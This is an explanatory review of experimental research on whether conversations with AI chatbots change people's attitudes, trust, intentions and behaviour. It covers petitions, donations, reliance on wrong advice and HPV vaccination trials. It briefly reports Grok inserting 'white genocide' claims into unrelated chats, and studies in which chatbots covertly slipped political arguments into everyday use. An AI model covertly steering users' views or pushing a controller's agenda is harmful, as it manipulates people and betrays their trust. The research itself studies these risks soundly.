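# Short conversations with AI: whether they change behaviour, and what argument quality and effortful thinking contribute

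## What is measured when an AI tries to persuade someone

Persuasion by conversational AI is the effect of a dialogue with a language model on what a person thinks or does. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes replies to what a person types. In early experiments, people read a single message written by a model. In many newer ones, people chat live with a model for a few minutes, on subjects such as immigration policy, conspiracy theories and charitable giving, and answer the same survey questions before and after. Their answers usually move towards the side the model argued.

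The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, notes that studies of AI influence generally measure how far people say they agree with a statement before and after exposure. Wardle (2026) observes that most research on using language models to correct false beliefs equates persuasion with short-term attitude change. These measurements leave open whether a person whose survey answer shifts after ten minutes with a chatbot has changed in any other way.

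### Trust, attitude, intention and behaviour

This report distinguishes four outcomes. *Trust in the AI* is how competent, honest and well-meaning a person judges the system to be. An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes something, and researchers nearly always measure it with the person's own rating on a scale. An *intention* is what a person says they will do. *Behaviour* is what researchers observe the person doing, such as signing, donating or getting vaccinated, or what the person later reports having done. Psychologists have long distinguished attitudes from intentions and behaviour, as the handbook chapter *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* (2021) does. They also distinguish attitudes from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true, although experiments on AI tend to measure both with the same kind of agreement scale.

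Marta, an invented example, is lukewarm about a plan to close the road outside her children's school to cars each morning. She rates the plan at 45 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), then spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it. Suppose the chatbot impresses her by citing accident figures and conceding that traffic would move to the next street, and she would happily ask it about something else. But she still needs the road to drive to work, so she rates the plan at 45 again. Only her trust in the AI has risen. Now suppose instead that her opinion of the chatbot doesn't improve, but she remembers its point about the narrow pavement and raises her rating to 60. If she neither plans to act on her new view nor does so, only her attitude has changed.

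The other two outcomes, intention and behaviour, are easier to isolate if Marta starts out as a supporter and scores 85 both before and after the chat. In one case, she writes on the questionnaire that she will speak at Thursday's council meeting, which had not occurred to her before, but she works late that day and doesn't go. The chat has changed her intention but not her behaviour. In another case, she would have signed a petition at any time in the past year, but nobody had asked her to. The chat ends with a link to one, and she signs. This changes her behaviour without changing her attitude or stated intention. Political scientists call this *mobilisation*, which means getting people who already agree to act.

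*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured stated views separately from two kinds of commitment, and the effects differed by subject. On public policy, talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations. On investments, it led people to stake bonus money but had no detectable effect on requests for professional advice. On health supplements, it changed people's preferences but neither kind of commitment.

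The outcomes are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, and a study's label for a measure does not always show which outcome it measured. Akbulut and colleagues count an expression of interest in signing a petition as a behavioural measure, but it is closer to an intention. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. The donation question in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) is also closer to an intention, because participants divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

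Carrillo and colleagues also asked people how much the conversation had changed their views. Their answers need not match the difference between two ratings. How persuasive a message *seems* to a reader is a separate measure from the four outcomes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticised OpenAI for basing a risk rating of its o1 model mainly on such impressions, because earlier research had found that they rarely correlate with a message's actual effect.

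### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with the usual design, covering 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. The participants came from Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid survey-takers. After a short writing test and a consent form that mentioned AI, each participant received one issue and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100.

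A computer then randomly assigned each participant's next task. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a later difference to the conversation because, with enough people, the groups start out similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and even traits that nobody measured.

In the persuasion group, the model had hidden instructions to persuade the participant of a particular stance, often using a specified strategy such as telling stories or supplying facts. Each conversation lasted 2 to 10 turns, with a turn consisting of a message from the participant and the model's reply. Participants could stop after 2 turns and still be paid, but on average the conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports conversations of similar length, with a median of 6 turns and 14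 minutes.

The control group often has a chat too, but about an unrelated subject. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants talked to a model about recycling, antibiotics, fluoride or artificial sweeteners. A neutral chat takes about as long as a persuasive one and is just as novel, so any difference between the groups should come from the attempt to persuade. Right after the chat, both groups rate the original statements again, and the researchers explain what the study was about.

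Not every study uses this kind of control. Chen and colleagues had their control group watch an unrelated video. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that, like the model, favoured one side. Those experiments therefore measure how much more effect a conversation with AI has than one-sided reading. Even if that difference is small, the conversation could still have a large effect compared with a neutral chat.

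Participants who drop out can also bias the comparison, if the persuasive chat drives away those it annoys. In the 707-issue study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at rates that differed somewhat between conditions. The researchers reran the analysis as if none of the dropouts had changed their minds, and the main results held.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people rate the plan to close the school road. The two groups of 500 both average 48 beforehand. Afterwards the persuasion group averages 59, and the group that chatted about recycling averages 50. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the groups after the conversations:

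59 − 50 = 9 percentage points (pp)

The persuasion group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked twice makes some people reconsider. The estimated effect of the persuasive conversation is therefore 9 points. In real samples, the groups' starting averages differ slightly by chance, and researchers correct for this by including each person's first rating in the calculation.

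The 9 pp shift is an average, so it would be the same whether the conversation had moved everyone by 9 points or had moved one person in five by 45 points and the rest not at all.

Percentage points also measure shares of people. If 30% of the control group and 40% of the persuasion group sign a petition, the effect is 10 pp. This differs from a shift on an agreement scale, where a 9 pp rise in average agreement does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Akbulut and colleagues report *odds ratios* instead. The odds of signing are the share who sign divided by the share who do not, so a move from 30% to 40% raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.67, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

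A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers divide effects by it to compare results from different scales. With an SD of 30, the invented effect of 9 pp is 0.3 SD. The same result can look small or large depending on the unit. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the effect of the same conversation was 21 pp.

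A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. For the invented study, it runs from roughly 5 to 13 pp. If it included zero, the data would be compatible with no effect. *Preregistration* means that researchers put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

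### The argument for concern

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode that Velez and colleagues use to introduce their study. A company or government that controls a chatbot's instructions could try the same thing more discreetly. Getting from that possibility to serious harm, to an election for instance, usually takes five premises:

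1. People will have such conversations.
2. The conversations change attitudes.
3. The change lasts.
4. It alters behaviour.
5. It does so for enough people to matter.

Each of these is an empirical claim, and each can fail on its own.

Participants in a paid experiment talk to the AI because they are paid to. Researchers in health communication call this forced exposure. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a trial of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, warns that forced exposure can easily make researchers overlook whether anyone would pick up the material unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues say of their own 707-issue study that it is unclear how many people would choose to sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI. Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot for everyday use and, in one group, instructed it to slip in arguments about basic income wherever the subject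 fitted. Over eight weeks, 40% of that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the group's attitudes moved by only 0.034 SD. People could be persuaded on the same policy, since attitudes moved about ten times as far in the open conversation, but the everyday chatbot seldom exposed them to the arguments.

The claim that conversations change attitudes is the best supported of the five, and the evidence for it has strengthened as models have improved. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found them more persuasive than advertisements.

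A change in attitude can fade within days. The main theory relevant to this is the elaboration likelihood model, in which people change their attitudes either by a central route, thinking hard about the arguments, or by a peripheral route, relying on cues such as how expert the speaker seems. The model predicts that changes by the central route last longer.

Evidence that AI changes attitudes does not show that it changes behaviour. In the petition experiments, AI had large effects on signing, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. This weakens the argument for concern in that a model that shifts opinions may not change behaviour. But a model could also mobilise people who already agree, as in Marta's case. The argument is then stronger because it no longer needs the premises that AI changes attitudes and that the change lasts, since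 one signature or vote on the right day is enough.

Whether enough people are affected depends on all the earlier steps together. The psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a series of stages from attention to action, and *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, the plan for a public campaign, concluded from his work that some of the audience drops out at each stage. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a million voters, or 20,000 people, have a persuasive conversation before an election. If it wins over one in ten of them, 2,000 people hold a new view. If 40% of those still hold it on polling day, 800 are left, and if half of them vote accordingly, the conversations have changed 400 votes.

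A persuader that won over everyone it talked to would raise the total to 4,000. Getting half the electorate to talk to the ordinary persuader would raise it to 10,000. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes this point about digital content in general, arguing that the most widely seen messages often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, while the most persuasive are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

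The same arithmetic can support the worry, because even a very small average effect could involve many people when the audience is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week, up from 200 million a year earlier. But people can use a chatbot without encountering a political argument in it, as the 40% in the basic-income experiment show.

Trust in the AI does not appear in any of the five premises. If it matters to the argument, it matters as a cause. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that trust affects how readily people accept what a source tells them and how closely they check it.

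## Trust in the AI, and why it need not change what people do

If trust in an AI helps it persuade people, they should do more of what it asks when they trust it more. Researchers can test this by making a chatbot seem more or less trustworthy and recording what people then do.

"Doing what the AI wants" covers two kinds of action, and both differ from trust. *Reliance* means using the system's advice in a task, such as answering a question. *Compliance* means making some sacrifice to do what it asks. Marta might trust the chatbot without relying on it, for example by checking its estimate of her detour on a map. Or she might doubt the estimate but use it anyway because she is in a hurry and has no other. Neither case shows whether she would comply if the chatbot suggested giving up her Thursday evening.

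In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) also treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They cite experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on an AI, but not how much they trust it.

### Trust and charitable giving

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied the personality a chatbot expressed through its language. They recruited 360 people in the EU and the UK who had given to charity before. Each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Optimistic versions told success stories, while pessimistic ones dwelt on loss and death.

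Participants then received an imaginary €10 and decided how much to give to the charity. After deciding, they rated the chatbot's competence, its benevolence, the risk of using it and their general trust in it. They also reported their empathy with the cause and their mood.

The experiment is a weak test of authority because people often didn't recognise that trait in the chatbot. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the chatbot as optimistic or pessimistic and 74% as rational or emotional, but only 59% as authoritative or submissive. When the chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than one person in four recognised the submissiveness.

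Ratings of competence differed most across the eight versions, and ratings of risk and benevolence differed slightly. For general trust the p-value was .06. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the versions had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. The single contrasts gave a clearer picture:

- Pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence than optimistic ones. They also left people in a worse mood, with less sense of control and less positive feelings about the cause.
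- Rational versions scored 0.36 points higher on competence than emotional ones.
- Submissive versions seemed slightly more benevolent than authoritative ones.
- Empathy with the cause, which the researchers measured with separate questions, did not detectably differ between versions.

Donations did not clearly differ across the eight versions either (p = .07). The pessimistic versions, which people trusted less, drew slightly more money (p = .05), but this difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Authority and reasoning style made no detectable difference.

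Yet people who trusted the chatbot more did give more. Each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. These associations do not show that a more trusted chatbot would raise more money. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding on their donation, and people who have just given money have a reason to think well of whoever asked for it. Generous people may also give high ratings to most things. Random assignment does not remove these problems, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's language, not people's trust in it.

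In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, donations tended in the opposite direction. For *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people talk to an optimistic or a pessimistic chatbot. Some first saw a happy or a distressing picture of a polar bear with cubs, and the rest saw no picture. Optimistic language raised ratings of trust, competence, benevolence and closeness, and lowered ratings of risk. People gave an average of €5.42 to the optimistic chatbot's charity and €4.82 to the pessimistic one's (p = .08).

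In this experiment, people who saw no picture reported more empathy with the cause than those who saw the distressing one, and they also gave more.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as evidence that changes in trust and empathy do not lead to consistent changes in giving. This is a fair reading for trust, but it fits empathy less well. The chatbot's language did not detectably change empathy in either experiment, and when the pictures changed empathy, giving changed too.

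The 2026 paper treats the two results for optimism as a contradiction and looks for a psychological explanation. One suggestion is that pessimistic chatbots put people in a bad mood, which they relieved by giving. But people who reported a better mood gave more, although giving may have improved their mood. A simpler explanation is that optimism and pessimism had little effect on giving in either study, and the averages differed in opposite directions by chance.

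Both experiments compared styles of asking. Neither included a group that received no appeal, so they cannot show whether talking to a chatbot raises donations at all. Other experiments, described later, have found large effects on donations.

Wei and colleagues found a similar gap between people's judgement of a chatbot and its effect on their attitudes. In their experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants then rated it about 1.6 points less persuasive on a seven-point scale, but their attitudes moved towards its position about as much as before. Because the announcement always came halfway through, the drop in ratings could partly reflect the order of the conversations. The sample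 is also too small to rule out a modest change in the effect on attitudes.

### How far a good impression spreads

A pleasant chat can improve someone's opinion of one chatbot without changing their opinion of AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of such chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 220 people to have either a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation.

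People enjoyed the conversation, and it made them less afraid of that chatbot. But it also made them more critical and realistic about what the chatbot could do.

The effect on views of AI in other fields was limited. Fear fell for familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not for more abstract or speculative ones, and hope about what AI could do for society did not change. These results are now dated, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and few participants in a new experiment would be using one for the first time.

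### Relying on an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on reliance on advice, as distinct from compliance, such as donating to a charity that a chatbot promotes. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct.

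The assistant built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful), depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the others got no feedback.

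| Experiment by Jones and colleagues | Feedback | Switched to the helpful assistant's answer | Switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: questions people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: questions people were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: questions people had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: questions people had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

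People who received feedback relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference, and the unhelpful assistant's lead of 48% to 38% could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 provides the most convincing comparison because the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. In Experiments 1 and 2, the groups with and without feedback took part at different times.

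Even with feedback, people adjusted only partly. In Experiment 1, those with the unhelpful assistant rated it as wrong most of the time (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) and said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in real life. Yet 61% had just switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance, given how unsure they were. The assistant had been wrong all four times they had seen it answer, which on two-choice questions is a reason to pick the other answer.

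Experiment 2 shows the difference between judgement and reliance most clearly. Nobody told participants the correct answers, but they still rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on the same scale). Yet they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the assistant's unreliability too weakly to act on it. Alternatively, because the ratings came at the end, people may have judged the assistant by how often they had gone along with it.

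Reliance can also change for reasons that have little to do with the relationship. Half the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. They followed this advice 17% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had a conversation. But with feedback, a good record still helped, with 25% following the helpful hints and 6% the unhelpful ones. On the main measure, a good record did not help detectably more in conversation. People may have learned whether the assistant's answer was a useful clue, much as they would learn whether to believe a petrol gauge.

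People tended to rely on the assistant heavily from the start and less once they found errors, rather than coming to rely on it gradually as it gave good answers. This matters outside the laboratory because people often ask an AI about things they cannot check. Someone who takes poor career advice may not find out it was poor for years, if ever. People with a higher need for cognition, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade.

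### Lowering trust with warnings

Warning people is an obvious remedy for relying on AI too much, and Zhou and colleagues tested it with 500 US adults. A comparison group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other groups read cards describing particular risks, with examples of bad answers. Some cards described risks of language models in general and others described risks in health care. Some groups also read why the models make such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five pre-written health conversations.

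The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 SD). Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones, while explaining the causes of errors had no clear additional effect. Scores also fell on the trust questionnaire's items about whether people would act on the AI's advice and share personal details with it.

The researchers expected warning cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health information, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.35 SD to an increase of 0.07 SD, so any overall benefit was probably tiny. Among participants who knew more about AI, however, those who saw the warnings reported more confidence than those in the comparison group.

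This result concerns how confident people feel, and their decisions can change even when their confidence doesn't. Zhou and colleagues found some sign of this. After warnings, participants' preference for AI over an ordinary web search weakened for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, though not detectably for companionship or lifestyle advice. But these preferences were also survey answers. The researchers did not observe anyone relying on an AI, so their experiment does not show whether warnings change what people do.

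### Why trust and action can come apart

One explanation is that trust is a judgement about the source, while an action also depends on how difficult or expensive it is and on people's habits, motives and alternatives. The reliance experiments fit this well, because what people already knew mattered alongside the assistant's record. After four errors, 61% still followed the unhelpful assistant when they had little idea of the answer, but only 21% did so when they had been confidently right.

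People's motives are a more likely explanation for the donation results than cost, because the €10 they gave away was imaginary. A person who cares about wildlife can give to a wildlife charity without having a high opinion of the chatbot that asked. In the 2026 experiment, each extra point of empathy with the cause was associated with €1.89 more in donations, a larger difference than for trust, although people reported both their empathy and their trust after donating.

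Trust ratings may also partly reflect mood, because people usually rate a chatbot minutes after talking to it, when a pleasant exchange is fresh in their minds. The pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and also seemed less competent. If some of the difference in trust was a difference in mood, there is less reason to expect it to affect giving.

The donation studies may also have been too small to detect an effect. The averages and spreads in the 2025 study give a 95% confidence interval of about −€0.20 to €1.40 for the effect of optimistic language. A study of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is about €1.10 or more.

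Compare that with the effect one might expect. Suppose trust and competence really do cause giving, at the rates seen in the 2026 experiment. Pessimistic language lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37, so it should have reduced donations by:

(0.22 × €0.97) + (0.37 × €0.92) ≈ €0.55

This is half of what such a study can reliably detect. The chatbots changed trust so little that the donation experiments could have missed a real effect of trust on giving. They are therefore weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, even though the 2026 result leaned in the opposite direction. Sample size explains the reliance results less easily, because similar numbers of people were enough to show a large effect of the assistant's record once there was feedback.

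Trust and compliance did rise together in an experiment where people talked to an AI for longer. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. They trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

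This is consistent with all three explanations. Installing an app is a small favour, and people had little reason to do it except that their partner had asked, so they had few motives besides trust. People also have more to base their trust on after a week than after three minutes of pleasant conversation. A gap of 28 pp is large enough to show up even in a small sample, although here it amounts to only about six people.

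But the experiment does not show that trust caused the compliance. The two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, so participants may simply have preferred the AI's suggestion. They also sent the AI most of their messages, and this greater contact could have increased both trust and compliance. Participants also thought the AI was a person, so their trust was not quite trust in AI.

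## Stated intentions and later behaviour in health and environmental studies

A stated intention should predict behaviour better than trust does, because it concerns the action itself. But people often don't do what they said they would, which psychologists call the *intention–behaviour gap*.

Suppose a chatbot persuades Marta to get her 12-year-old daughter vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. She puts her chance of arranging it this year at 80 out of 100. Then she forgets about it for a month. When she remembers, she finds that the vaccine costs more than she expected, or that the clinic has no appointments outside her working hours. Her husband or daughter may also object. Any of these can keep her from acting on a sincere intention.

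Marta may also never have had a firm intention. Moving a slider to 80 commits her to nothing, and a high number is the agreeable answer after a chatbot has spent three minutes recommending a vaccine. This possibility matters when a study finds higher intentions but no change in behaviour. Cheaper vaccines or easier booking might turn the new intentions into vaccinations if practical obstacles are to blame, but would achieve little if people were only being agreeable.

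### Three minutes with a chatbot about the HPV vaccine

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, followed parents for 45 days after a conversation about the HPV vaccine. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom through online survey panels. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in the UK) who, as far as the parent knew, had not received the vaccine. On average, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 out of 100.

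About a week after this first survey, the parents entered one of four randomly assigned groups:

- **No message:** parents only answered the questions again.
- **Public health materials:** parents spent at least three minutes on a text of about 600 words from their own country's health agency.
- **Default chatbot:** parents chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them. The researchers also gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style, often with bullet points.
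- **Conversational chatbot:** this was the same, except that the model had to sound conversational and keep each message to three sentences.

The table shows how much higher intentions were than in the no-message group, in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
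| Default chatbot | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

Both chatbots raised intentions at first, but the default one did no better than the official text and the conversational one did worse. Only the official text had a clear effect at 45 days. However, the 2.2-point difference between it and the default chatbot at that point could easily be due to chance, so its effect may not have lasted longer.

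The immediate results may make the chatbots look slightly more effective than they were. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents began the session but left before answering the question about intentions, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Parents with missing answers were initially a little more hesitant about vaccines. The researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates, which helps only if the parents who left resembled those who stayed in relevant ways.

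None of the groups reported detectably more vaccinations than the no-message group at either follow-up. The US parents also saw a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy. Nobody who had read the official text clicked it, and so few people in the other groups did that the comparison is almost uninformative. No group became detectably more willing to donate part of their study payment to an immunisation charity.

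### Whether the trial could have found an effect on vaccination

The question about intentions covered the next 12 months, but the study ended after 45 days. A parent who planned to raise the matter at the child's next check-up could still have done so after the study ended. Sehgal and colleagues note that 45 days may be too short, since parents have to make an appointment and may need to see a paediatrician.

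A rough calculation shows how small an effect one should expect by then. Take the default chatbot's 12-point effect literally, as 12 extra vaccinations per 100 children over the year. If these were spread evenly, the first 45 days would contain:

12 × (45 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.5 extra vaccinations per 100 children

This is probably too high, because most of the rise in intentions had disappeared by day 45.

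About 220 parents per group were still answering at that point. If 7% of the no-message group had vaccinated their child, the chatbot would have had to raise that figure to about 15% for groups of this size to have an 80% chance of revealing a difference. Detecting a rise from 7% to 8.5% would take about 5,000 parents per group.

The estimates are correspondingly imprecise. For the default chatbot, the odds ratio for vaccination by day 45 was 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.3. If the true rate without a message was 7%, this interval corresponds to a vaccination rate of about 6% to 20% with the chatbot. The estimates for the official text (1.6) and the conversational chatbot (1.1) were also above 1, but this adds little evidence because all three comparisons use the same no-message group. An unusually low number of vaccinations in that group would raise all three estimates.

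The trial therefore makes it unlikely that a three-minute conversation with a chatbot caused a large increase in vaccination, but it cannot distinguish between no effect and the modest effect that the parents' answers implied.

### Two weeks of access to a chatbot in China

A larger trial did find a change in behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province in early 2024. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual parents, a design called a *cluster trial*. Parents in 90 classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, while those in the other 90 received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

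The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database that public health experts had checked. The database covered facts about the vaccine, prices, clinic locations and how to book. Parents could choose between an "expert" that gave detailed answers with references and a warmer "nurse".

After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had a daughter who was vaccinated or had an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Parents in the chatbot group were also more likely to have asked a health professional about the vaccine (49% compared with 18%).

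Most of the 7.1% were bookings. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had booked and 17 girls had received a dose, compared with 24 parents and one girl in the usual-care group. The researchers checked the vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for the bookings. Some bookings may never lead to a vaccination. Families in these areas pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them prefer costs about $183 a dose and often has a waiting list of six months or more.

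The chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness to vaccinate. The share of willing parents fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. So in China behaviour changed without a detectable change in intentions, the reverse of what happened in the three-country trial.

This is plausible because nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing at the start. Their obstacles were more likely to be practical, such as not knowing where to go or not getting round to it. The chatbot probably did more to get willing parents to act than to change the minds of reluctant ones. The study also recorded parents only as willing or not, so it would have missed a change from "willing" to "strongly willing".

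But the conversations may not account for the whole effect. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, which also reminded them about the vaccine, while parents in the usual-care group got no such reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have increased interest.

The trial's figures give some reason to take this seriously. The researchers could match 1,051 parents to a conversation with the chatbot, and 69 of them (6.6%) had booked or vaccinated. By subtraction, 23 of the other 243 parents in the chatbot group (9.5%) had also done so. Some of those 243 probably did use the chatbot, since matching could fail if a parent mistyped their details or another family member used it. Still, if the conversations had produced most of the effect, confirmed users would probably have booked or vaccinated at a higher rate than the rest of their group.

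Parents who used the chatbot more often were more likely to book or vaccinate (9.2% compared with 4.5%), but this may only be because parents already planning to act came back with questions. The number of questions they asked made no detectable difference.

### Why the two vaccine trials differ

| | Sehgal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the chatbot | One conversation of at least three minutes | Two weeks of access, with a link every four days |
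| Setting | Paid online surveys in three countries | Schools in China, with teachers helping to recruit |
| Comparison | No message, or official materials | Usual local promotion |
| Parents at the start | Average intention of 27 out of 100 | 73% willing |
| Behaviour counted | Reported vaccination | Recorded vaccination or reported booking |
| Last follow-up | 45 days | Two weeks |

The two trials measured different outcomes, but they can be compared on vaccinations alone. In China, the vaccination rate was 1.3% with the chatbot and 0.1% without it, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The three-country trial had almost no chance of detecting a gap that small, so the two results are compatible. If Sehgal and colleagues had asked about appointments, they might have found an effect too.

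The amount of conversation is also a weaker explanation than "two weeks" suggests, because a typical parent in China logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. A minority talked for much longer, but most parents' conversations were about as short as those in the other trial.

The effects of the remaining differences are harder to separate. Every parent in the Chinese chatbot group got the conversations, the reminders and the practical information about booking, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well, because no group received one. In the three-country trial, the chatbots did poorly in that comparison. No trial used the same chatbot in both settings, so the effect of Chinese schools, prices and waiting lists remains unknown.

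Other evidence suggests that practical help matters. Sehgal and colleagues cite two recent trials in which chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing in China. Both chatbots were part of a health service, and neither relied purely on a language model. The same researchers earlier found that a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but did not affect their intentions to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. Obstacles to an action can therefore weaken a chatbot's effect on intentions as well as on behaviour.

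### Green intentions and imaginary shopping

Most environmental studies have measured intentions but not later behaviour. In *OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025), 900 people learned about threats to the ocean in one of three ways. Some read a scientific text with a picture of a beluga whale, a jellyfish or a seahorse. Others read a story told by an animated version of the animal. The rest had a short conversation with the animated animal, which used a small version of GPT-4o and spoke its replies aloud.

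Compared with the scientific text, the conversation raised intentions to cut down on plastic and buy refillable products by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. People also picked more sustainable products in an imaginary shop. The conversation had no detectable effect on support for climate policies, willingness to share information about climate change or reported use of plastic.

The question about plastic use covered the past week, and participants answered it before and after a single session, so they had no opportunity to behave differently in between. The result is therefore not evidence of an intention–behaviour gap. One participant promised in the chat, "Yes, I'll skip the straw next time", but nobody checked whether they did.

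Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups and followed them for about two months. Four groups each spoke aloud for at least five minutes with a different animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to an ordinary chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

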